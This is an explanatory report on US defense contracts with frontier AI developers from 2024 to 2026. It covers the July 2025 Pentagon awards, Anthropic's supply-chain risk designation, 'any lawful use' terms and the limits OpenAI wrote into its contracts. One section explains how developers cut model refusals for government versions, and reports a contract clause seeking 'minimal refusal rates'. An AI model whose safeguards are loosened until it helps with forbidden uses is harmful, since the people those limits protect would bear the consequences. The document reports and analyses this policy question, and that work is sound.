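# National security contracts and AI developers' influence on governments

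## Defense contracts with AI developers and the two claims about them

Since 2024, the companies that train the most capable AI models have been selling them to military and intelligence agencies, mostly in the United States. These companies, usually called frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their main defense customer is the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Much of what outsiders know about the wording of these contracts comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which is based on more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet sued to obtain.

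Some AI developers with defense contracts also warn that advanced AI could do serious harm, and they press governments for safeguards. Defenders of the contracts say that security agencies listen to a company's views on AI safety when it works with them. Critics say the work ties the company to the state's priorities and takes away its freedom to object. Both claims are hard to check, and both could be true of the same company at the same time.

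### How a model reaches a defense agency

A developer may contract directly with an agency, as the four companies did in July 2025. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power and software over a network, may offer the developer's model to agencies that already buy its services. An integrator, a contractor such as Palantir, may build the model into its own system, which the military then uses. The same model can be supplied in all three ways at once.

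The Pentagon keeps classified and unclassified networks separate, and a model needs approval for the kind of data it will handle. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the Pentagon, lists the approvals the company obtained for its model Claude: a high-security federal cloud authorization, permission to handle "Impact Level" 4 and 5 workloads (sensitive but unclassified data, on the Pentagon's scale for cloud systems), and Top Secret clearances for the company's facility and staff. The clearances took 18 months of vetting.

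How much a developer can see after deployment depends on the arrangement. Anthropic says that once Claude supports military operations through a partner's platform, the company cannot access the model, directly see how people use it or enforce its own rules. It can shape the model only beforehand. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for classified work, in which the models stay in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and company engineers with security clearances help the government on site. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic wrote its account to win a case. If both are roughly right, the same written limit could be much more effective in one contract than in another.

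The July 2025 deals were prototype "other transaction" agreements, a flexible kind of US defense contract for trying out new technology. Most ordinary procurement rules do not apply to them. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they prefer contracts the parties negotiate and revise as they go over contracts with fixed requirements. He recommended that Congress widen the Pentagon's authority to use other transactions. The form of contract matters for influence because these agreements involve repeated negotiation between the two sides, while buying software licences off a price list would not.

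The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon may pay under the contract. Actual payments are often far lower, so a ceiling is a poor measure of how much a company relies on the money.

A usage policy is the set of rules a developer sets for how customers may use its models. Anthropic says it has never offered a model to any customer without one, and that its government customers worked under a special addendum. It also calls the policy "just a contractual limitation", which is accurate. The policy gives the developer grounds to complain or end the deal, but it cannot by itself stop anyone from typing a forbidden request. A contract term allowing "any lawful use" removes even those grounds when a use is legal, because the government may then proceed even if the developer's policy forbids it.

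The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 because the company refused to accept that term without exceptions for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This designation is a formal finding that buying from a company endangers national security, and it can shut the company out of defense contracts and subcontracts. The Pentagon issued two designations under separate statutes. A California court threw out one in August and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

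### The claim that contracts win a hearing on safety

The case for contracts has four steps. A contract brings a developer's staff into regular contact with officials. That contact builds trust and knowledge on both sides. Officials who trust the staff and understand the technology then listen when the company warns of a danger. They decide something differently as a result.

OpenAI has come closest to saying this in its own name. On July 8, 2026, it published national security principles along with an announcement, *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which says the role of AI companies is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". In the principles, OpenAI commits to building officials' understanding of AI through "contractual negotiations, ongoing operational work, knowledge sharing, and public policy debates". It adds that this engagement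 should help identify uses for which AI is not yet ready or reliable enough. Of these four activities, only the negotiations and the operational work need a contract, since a company can share knowledge and join public debates without selling anything.

Anthropic makes a different argument. In its brief, it calls itself "committed to defending the United States" and describes its special government models as keeping its "unwavering commitment to safety and responsible AI development". It presents the work as a duty to the country, with safety as a condition on how the company does it. Reading the whole four-step chain into these statements would overinterpret them.

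The agreements provide for contact between the companies and the Pentagon. According to The Intercept, all four agreements of July 2025 contain an "information sharing" provision under which the companies "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI and give feedback on its plans for adopting the technology. The companies also agreed to brief officials on how their models perform and where the field is heading, and to join tabletop exercises, which are discussions of a simulated crisis. They were also to provide "risk forecasting", which bears directly on safety because it was meant to help the Pentagon understand the dangers of coming models and "avoid strategic surprise". In March 2026 OpenAI reported a further plan for a Pentagon working group with leaders from the frontier developers, the cloud providers and the department's own policy and operational staff. These commitments are not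 evidence of who took part or what anyone did with the advice.

The later steps of the argument need more support. A developer might make at least two kinds of safety request. One concerns the Pentagon's own conduct, such as whether a person must approve a strike, and the officials who manage a contract may have some say in that. The other concerns rules for the whole industry, such as a duty to test models before release. Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department are more likely to decide those rules, and a Pentagon contract would help a developer influence them only if someone passed its requests on, or if a reputation as a good partner gave it access elsewhere in government. That may well happen, but it is an additional assumption.

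A customer that trusts a company can also still refuse what it asks for. By Anthropic's account, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a February 2026 meeting where he also told the company to drop its limits or face penalties. Anthropic had the clearances, the working relationship and a meeting with the secretary, but the decision still went against it.

### The claim that contracts change the developer

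Critics focus on governments' influence over developers. They argue that revenue, classified work and the fear of exclusion pressure a developer into adapting its rules, research and public statements.

Revenue is the most obvious of these, though ceiling values make its size hard to estimate. A company that hopes for a follow-on contract has a reason to write rules the customer will accept. The influence of classified work is harder to see. Under the July 2025 agreements, the Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions and on threats "to inform development / release of technologies", so military needs could influence what the companies build and when they release it. Staff cannot discuss what they learn in classified briefings with outsiders or most of their colleagues, which makes any change of direction harder for others to question. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University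 of Cambridge who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the terms have company engineers "working in lockstep" with the military. She also doubts the limits the companies advertise, because they agreed to work on "autonomous systems" long before they began to speak of firm red lines.

Other developers could see from Anthropic's case that exclusion was a risk. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) described three of them negotiating their own terms with the Pentagon in February 2026, while it was threatening Anthropic. The government then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the summary in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*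 (2026). A company thinking of refusing therefore has to consider that it might lose other customers as well as the contract.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* covers an October 2026 court filing in which 17 former officials, including a former director of national intelligence, also argued that no company can keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". They were urging a court to reconsider its ruling, and their claim is only an informed prediction about how companies will behave.

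Two researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the technology industry, make a different and in some ways harsher criticism. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean using the terms of safety engineering without their substance. Their main example is the safety case. In aviation or nuclear power, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one specific use in one defined setting, given a tolerable level of risk set in advance. For equipment at the strictest grade they cite, the chance of failure when called upon must be between 0.001% and 0.01%. They write that developers use the same term for arguments that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or specifying a use. A military buyer who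 recognizes the term may then approve a system that has never met the standard that the term implies in aviation or nuclear power.

Khlaaf and West blame the developers themselves, along with organizations devoted to AI safety, for loosening safety standards. They argue that these groups used talk of an arms race with China and of speculative "existential" risks to speed up military adoption. Their paper therefore supports the part of the second claim that says military work and weakened safety occur together, but it gives much less support to the idea that the state caused the weakening.

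It also weakens the first claim, because a defender of the contracts would probably cite the risk-forecasting clause as the channel through which warnings reach the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies reporting on the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. If she is right, a developer could pass every step of the chain, change a decision, and leave the military less safe than before. Whether someone wants the Pentagon to hear developers' warnings about advanced AI, or objects to it hearing them at all, depends largely on whether they think those warnings are broadly sound.

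The second claim also has a weakness, because companies change their positions for many reasons. OpenAI says its 2026 principles evolved because of changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the threats that governments face. Competition or sincere conviction could also produce the same shift. Anthropic kept two limits under heavy pressure, so companies do not always give in, although what happened next may have taught others to give in sooner.

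### The government's answer

The Trump administration holds that officials who answer to voters, not a supplier, should decide how the country uses force. After an early court ruling in the administration's favour, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "operational control" belongs to the president as commander-in-chief and to the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In a memorandum in the Anthropic case, the Pentagon accused the company of seeking an "operational veto" over military operations.

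Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully. He speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming part of military systems and then keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An army that has planned around a tool cannot easily do without it mid-campaign, so on this view a condition that looks modest at signing can become a real constraint later, even if the vendor means no harm.

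Almost everyone in the dispute accepts the general principle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and the company denies ever asking to approve operations. OpenAI's principles leave the question of who decides to accountable democratic institutions. Khlaaf and West hold that in a democracy technologists should measure risks, while legislatures, regulators and public deliberation determine which risks are acceptable, so a defense secretary acting alone would hardly meet their standard.

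The main disagreement is about what limiting AI to "lawful" uses would still allow. Anthropic argues that existing law does not account for what AI can do with vast amounts of information about Americans, so a use could be legal only because no legislator had foreseen it. The government in effect replies that lawmakers should close such a gap, not a seller through its terms of service. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, which would address both points if Congress passed it.

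### Access, influence and independence

Arguments about these contracts often conflate access, influence and independence. Access means that officials meet with a developer and listen to it, whether or not they do what it asks. Influence means that a government decision differs from what it would have been without the developer's input. Independence is a developer's ability to refuse a contract term, criticise the government or end the relationship, and withstand the consequences.

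A seat on a Pentagon working group gives a company access, which becomes influence only if it changes a decision. A company without a seat may still have influence through a published argument or a lawsuit. Independence comes in degrees because it depends on the consequences of refusing the government. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon, but it is unclear whether a smaller company could survive the same penalties.

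To credit a contract with influence over a decision, one needs answers to four questions:

1. What did the developer ask for, and when?
2. Did the contract carry the request, through a clause, a meeting or a person that would not have been there without it?
3. Did the decision change?
4. Could another route explain the change?

Companies tend not to address the last question in their statements. Hiring, for example, is another route to influence. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Officials may listen to someone with more than 15 years in defense policy whether or not her employer holds a contract.

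In a hypothetical case that illustrates the questions, a developer called Larch has a prototype agreement with a defense agency, whose analysts use Larch's model to summarise intercepted messages. In February, Larch's engineers notice that the model sometimes makes up the sender of a message. At a technical meeting in March, which the agreement requires, they ask the agency to test every new version for this fault before analysts receive it. The agency adopts the rule in June.

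The request is specific and has a date. The contract provided the channel for it, since the meeting took place because of the agreement and the official who drafted the rule attended. If a January draft has no such test and the June text does, the decision also changed. Larch would probably announce a success at this point. But suppose the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, had recommended the same test in an April audit. The most useful document would then be a draft from late March, after the meeting and before the audit. If that draft already contains the test, Larch has a good case. If the test first appears in May, the audit explains the change at least as well, and Larch can prove only that it had access.

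In an extended version of the example, Larch also takes its name off a public letter in May that asks Congress for outside audits of military AI, a week after an agency official remarks that the letter makes contract renewal awkward. The same questions apply with the roles reversed: what the agency wants, whether the pressure comes through the contract, whether Larch changes course, and whether it would have done so anyway. If Larch's board voted in April to stop signing public letters of any kind, the contract probably has little to do with the withdrawal. Without such a vote, Larch may have won its testing rule but withdrawn its signature to keep the contract.

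## What the developers sold to defense and intelligence agencies, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and about a week later reports appeared that it was working on software for the Pentagon. By October it had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy commercial services quickly, according to Fortune (2024). In November, most of the military's use of generative AI still appeared to consist of minor projects and tests (Fortune, 2024). Eighteen months later, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks.

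### Sales through partners, November 2024 to June 2025

Anthropic reached the military through companies that already worked with it. In November 2024 it partnered with Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to supply Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) cites the deal as a sign that Anthropic's defense work "was not peripheral". It adds that AWS later promoted Anthropic's models for secure government systems, including plans for its Top Secret cloud region. The partnership apparently put Claude on classified systems well before its competitors, though Anthropic supplied it through an integrator.

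Meta, by contrast, opened Llama to US defense agencies and their contractors that same month. Llama is a family of models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are free to download. An agency can run Llama on its own machines, where Meta cannot see how people use it. Llama therefore does not fit well with the argument that military work gets officials to listen to a company, since an agency can download a model without meeting anyone from Meta.

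In December 2024, OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons systems, on defenses against drones. In January 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could host in their own Microsoft cloud, and in June it grouped its public-sector work under the name OpenAI for Government. That same month, Anthropic released Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers.

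### The prototype agreements of July 2025

On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model uses software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. Chomsky recounts in *U.S. Department of War's GenAI.mil reaches one million users* that OpenAI had already presented a Pentagon pilot with the same ceiling as part of the OpenAI for Government launch.

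The contracts describe their purpose very broadly. According to The Intercept, the prototypes were to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications from logistics to warfighting. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* lists Google's distributed cloud systems and its existing work with the Navy and Air Force, while xAI offered its Grok 4 model, custom models for classified settings, and engineers to work alongside the customer. Google also agreed to lead seminars on responsible AI and to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI.

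Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) explained that the four companies would compete, within their ceilings, for task orders, which are separate instructions to do a particular piece of work. In principle, one company could win most of the orders and another very few. Staff could also use several commercial models that CDAO was already supplying through an Army workspace run on Ask Sage's software, and through larger data systems such as Maven Smart System, the Palantir product that the military uses for battlefield awareness and target recognition.

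The Intercept found that later versions of the agreements listed additional items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

### GenAI.mil and the cheap civilian offers

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its employees can use commercial models for unclassified work. It launched with Google's Gemini for Government, which Google Cloud (2025) said could reach 3 million civilian and military personnel. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025) describes Gemini as the first of several such products. Officials said at the time that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow.

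Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok did not join GenAI.mil until August 31, 2026, and that Claude never joined because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended that plan. By the time Grok joined, SpaceX had absorbed xAI, and the vendor supplying Grok was called Starshield AI. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would join more than six months earlier, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

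The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported over a million unique users after the platform's first two months. After five months, the Pentagon counted 1.3 million users, who had written "tens of millions of prompts" and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Many may have tried it once just to comply with an order, since Hegseth had said in his launch message that he expected every member of the workforce to log in. Tens of millions of prompts across 1.3 million people is also only about 15 to 70 each over five months, or about three a week at most.

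*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official with access to GenAI.mil who claimed to get as much done at home in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription as in four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil had no interface through which other software could call the models, and added, "I can't build agents". That is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's count of hundreds of thousands of agents. The official may have lacked a feature that others had, or the Pentagon may count very simple automations as agents. We can't tell which from one anonymous complaint, but it is a reason to be cautious about the Pentagon's totals.

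Civilian agencies got similar products for almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, negotiated offers from several developers, including one that priced Claude at $1. Companies that charge so little presumably hope for some other benefit, such as agencies continuing to use their products after the price rises.

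On October 27, 2026, Anthropic announced a new GSA agreement under which agencies pay for what they use, at a 40% discount and with no minimum, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. The agreement covers all three branches of the federal government as well as state, local, tribal and territorial bodies, and replaces the $1 offer, which was to expire four days later. Anthropic says around 500 government organisations use Claude and that weekly users of Claude for Government have risen about eightfold since February 2026, but nobody has independently verified those figures. The company signed the agreement a month after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company, so its break with the Pentagon did not stop it from selling to the rest of the government.

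### Classified networks in 2026

Until early 2026, Claude was almost the only AI model the Pentagon used for classified work. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake, regardless of one's view of the dispute with Anthropic.

The Pentagon tried to extend the July 2025 agreements to classified networks. Anthropic refused the new terms, but its competitors accepted follow-up deals. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren dates xAI's deal to February 2026 (Warren, 2026). The Intercept obtained OpenAI's amended contract, which is dated February 27. The amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside military units, including the combatant commands that run operations in each region.

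On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. It added Oracle a few hours later (Breaking Defense, 2026). The agreements, set out in the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, permit "lawful operational use" of the companies' technology.

Of the eight companies the Pentagon calls "leading frontier artificial intelligence companies", only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, through xAI, clearly belonged among the developers of the most capable models. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and Oracle and AWS are best known in this market for providing the computing that runs other companies' models. Reflection had not yet publicly released a model, as Warren pointed out when she asked how the Pentagon had chosen it. The Pentagon had more suppliers than before, but the number of top models it could switch between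 was much closer to three than to eight.

By September, according to Michael, personnel were using newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok in Maven. He said they liked ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both". He was defending a decision to replace Claude, and he gave no test results.

### The main US deals in order

The table leaves out small pilots and purchases through resellers. Its ceiling column is mostly empty because the parties published so few figures.

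| Date | Developer | Agency or partner | Product | Ceiling value | Network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Anthropic | Palantir, AWS | Claude | None published | AWS government cloud | Wei and Shu |
| Nov 2024 | Meta | Defense agencies and contractors | Llama | None; free download | User's own | Company announcement |
| Dec 2024 | OpenAI | Anduril | Models for drone defense | None published | Not stated | Company announcement |
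| Jan 2025 | OpenAI | Government agencies | ChatGPT Gov | None published | Agency's own Microsoft cloud | Company announcement |
| Jun 2025 | Anthropic | National security agencies | Claude Gov | None published | Classified | Company announcement |
| Jul 14, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | CDAO | Prototypes, mainly agentic tools | $200 million each | Not stated | CDAO |
| Aug 2025 | Anthropic and others | GSA | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government and rival products | None; Claude priced at $1 | Unclassified | Business Today |
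| Dec 9, 2025 | Google | Pentagon (GenAI.mil) | Gemini for Government | None published | Impact Level 5 | Google Cloud |
| Feb 2026 | xAI | Pentagon | Grok | None published | Classified | Warren |
| Feb 27, 2026 | OpenAI | Pentagon | Models and embedded engineers | None published | Classified | The Intercept |
| May 1, 2026 | Google, OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) and five others | Pentagon | Models, chips and cloud services | None published | Impact Levels 6 and 7 | Department of War |
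| Aug 31, 2026 | OpenAI, SpaceX (xAI) | Pentagon (GenAI.mil) | ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government | None published | Impact Level 5 | Vincent |
| Oct 27, 2026 | Anthropic | GSA | Claude, at a 40% discount | None; pay per use | Up to sensitive unclassified | Business Today |

### What the government versions changed

An ordinary chatbot sends prompts to servers shared by the developer's customers. The government versions run in environments approved for one of the Pentagon's Impact Levels. GenAI.mil is at Level 5, the highest for unclassified material. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026), and Level 7 covers even more sensitive material.

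Moving a model into one of these environments can take months. Work on a ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information began in February 2026, and in June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). It went live at the end of August. The industry's leading model can change within weeks, so a delay of that length could leave soldiers with an older model than the one on their phones.

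Fortune (2026) reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps its data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train models on it. This protects the Pentagon's information, but it also means that OpenAI cannot train on military conversations to correct mistakes that appear only in military work. OpenAI would have to learn of those mistakes in some other way, perhaps from the engineers it sends or the meetings its contract requires. ChatGPT Mil's core features are the familiar ones of chat, files, projects and custom assistants, and the Pentagon intends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

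The most important change for safety is how often the models refuse requests. Developers train public models to decline some requests, and a model that cannot tell who is asking may treat a secret document as a leak. It may also refuse an analyst who wants a summary of a bomb-making manual seized in a raid. When Anthropic released Claude Gov, it said the models refuse less when handling classified material. A developer can reduce refusals through further training, standing instructions to the model, or looser settings on the separate filters around it.

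A lower refusal rate could therefore mean that the model has stopped refusing legitimate requests, or that it now helps with requests its developer says it forbids. Evaluators would have to test each kind of request separately to find out which, because one overall percentage combines them.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a document labelled "P00003", an expanded version of OpenAI's prototype contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause in a draft, OpenAI rejected it and the signed contract does not contain it. There is some reason to question that account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, none of the documents it received were marked as drafts, and a separate document shows that both sides agreed to a version of P00003 on February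 6, 2026. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse. If the whole account is accurate, this is also one of the few visible cases in which a developer got the Pentagon to drop a contract term. That would be influence in a fairly strict sense, though over OpenAI's own product, not wider policy. Only the signed contract can confirm whether the Pentagon dropped the term.

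### What the public record leaves out

The ceilings are almost the only prices on record, and they do not show what anyone was paid. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) makes the best attempt at a wider figure, putting the amount earmarked for nine AI companies' Pentagon work in the last fiscal year at more than $5.8 billion. The magazine chose companies that had recently received CDAO awards or owned a large stake in one that had, so a good part of the total is probably for cloud computing and other services unrelated to frontier models. The total also measures money set aside for this work, which had not necessarily been paid.

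Spending by intelligence agencies is even harder to track. The announcements mention intelligence customers only in general terms and give no contract values. When the government buys Claude as part of a system from an integrator such as Palantir, the contract is with the integrator, so a search of Anthropic's contracts would not show Anthropic's share.

The contract pages The Intercept obtained include OpenAI's agreement for classified networks but not the equivalent agreements for Google and xAI, which the government had not yet handed over. OpenAI's agreement has a section titled "System Oversight," which the government blacked out completely. The Intercept notes that the Google and xAI documents have no such section. This could mean that those companies have less say over how the military uses their models, but the comparison is premature without their classified agreements.

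Congress has known little more than the press. Warren wrote on July 6, 2026, that despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had given no details of the new contracts except that they permitted "lawful operational use" on classified systems. She asked for the full texts and every change either side had proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any other company terms that it had not offered Anthropic. The answers would help show whether any developer got the Pentagon to change a term, because that requires comparing the first draft with the final one, and press releases describe only the final one.

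The government may not have some of the missing information. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts that the Pentagon always has the data to monitor how these systems perform, because so much of their design is proprietary.

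## Limits on military use written into contracts

A developer that gets a restriction into a Pentagon contract sets a small part of security policy, because the clause binds the agency that signs it, unlike advice given at a meeting, which officials can ignore. If defense work gives these companies influence, that influence should be visible in the contract terms.

### How a company's rule becomes a limit on the military

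A restriction usually begins in the developer's public usage policy, which the company writes and can loosen on its own, as OpenAI did when it dropped its ban on military uses. A policy written for the public may forbid ordinary intelligence work, so government customers negotiate exceptions, and the remaining limits go into the contract. If the contract also specifies which document takes precedence when the two conflict, the public policy may no longer affect that customer.

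The developer can back up the clause with a technical safeguard, such as training the model to refuse forbidden requests or running a classifier that blocks them. Someone then has to look for forbidden uses that get past the safeguard. The last step is the remedy, which is what the developer can do if the customer breaks the term. The only remedy OpenAI names for its Pentagon agreement is ending the contract, which is of little use if OpenAI never learns of the breach.

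### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" rule

On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI and innovation, including a new AI strategy, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes Hegseth as writing that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave an under secretary 180 days, or until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services.

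According to Defense One (2026), the effect was that a use of AI would have to meet only the legal standard that the department applies to force in general, not a higher one specific to AI. Hegseth made the same point more bluntly in his speech. He said that responsible AI now meant accurate systems that operate "within the laws governing the activities of the department" (quoted in Hendrix, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026), and that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

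The rules on military AI come from the Constitution, statutes, presidential orders and the Pentagon's own directives. The executive branch can rewrite the orders and directives without asking Congress, so one party to a contract that permits "any lawful use" can change part of what the contract allows. That wording also does not by itself forbid a use that breaks an internal policy but no law.

### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

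Anthropic's limits cover mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but people sometimes describe them in terms that would change what is banned. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told Hendrix that the Pentagon could not use Claude for surveillance on Americans, or to deploy autonomous weapons "without sufficient human oversight". A ban on all surveillance of Americans would rule out surveillance of a single suspect, which a ban on mass surveillance would allow. A ban on autonomous weapons without sufficient oversight would allow weapons that have it, so someone would have to decide how much is sufficient.

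Either way, the limits do not restrict most military uses. Claude could still help analysts sort foreign intercepts, draft plans or propose targets for an officer to approve. Toh traced the dispute to reports that the military had used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. A soldiers' raid to capture a foreign leader does not obviously cross either limit, so the dispute seems to have begun over a use that Anthropic's terms may well have allowed. It ended with the Pentagon declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

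Toh also asked whether the disputed uses are lawful. If a court would find mass surveillance of Americans illegal, "any lawful use" already excludes it, and Anthropic's clause against it doesn't change which uses are permitted.

But repeating the ban in the contract would still have a practical effect, because the company could object as soon as it learned of the use. Without its own clause, it would have to wait for a court to rule the use illegal, and secrecy keeps many such cases out of court. The government called this power to object a veto. Much of the dispute makes more sense as a disagreement about who interprets the law than about which uses are acceptable.

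### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI published part of its agreement for classified networks on February 28, 2026, together with three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons systems, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The contract language is weaker than the red lines. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

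The surveillance clause has a similar gap. It prohibits "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", consistent with existing authorities that include the Fourth Amendment, two statutes and an executive order. The clause would arguably allow a monitoring program that had some constraint.

Hegseth had refused Anthropic on these same points a few hours before he announced a deal with OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports speculation among observers that OpenAI's safeguards must be weaker than the ones Anthropic had wanted or, at worst, "completely toothless". After widespread criticism, Altman said OpenAI had quickly negotiated stricter terms (The Intercept, 2026).

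The new wording, dated March 2, prohibits the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also records the Pentagon's understanding that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This improves on the February text, which did not mention bought data. Recording the Pentagon's own understanding also helps, because officials would find it harder to adopt a narrower reading later.

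The ban is still hedged. It applies to "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws", so it might not cover a search for foreigners that also picks up Americans' records. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. The two paragraphs of new language that OpenAI published do not contain this promise, so any legal force it has depends on other parts of the contract.

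OpenAI's July 2026 principles repeat the three red lines without conditions and, as quoted by Broadband Breakfast, present them as terms of the company's contracts. Unless the parties have rewritten the weapons clause since February, the principles overstate what it prohibits. OpenAI could hold to the stricter version through its own safeguards, but the Pentagon has not agreed to that version in any wording OpenAI has published.

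I would count the March amendment as a small gain in influence for OpenAI. The company used its contract to ask for a change, and the text changed. The next official who considers buying location data will have to get around a sentence that did not exist in February. However, OpenAI also writes that the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and was not planning any. If so, the amendment probably changed little beyond the wording. The timing also suggests that the change came more from public criticism, which was embarrassing both parties that week, than from trust built up through working together.

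Much less is known about Google's and xAI's contracts. The phrase "lawful operational use" in the Pentagon's May 2026 announcement does not show whether either company obtained exceptions like OpenAI's.

### The civilian government's version

GSA, which buys for civilian agencies, came close to giving them the same rights. On March 6, 2026, it issued a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) traces the draft.

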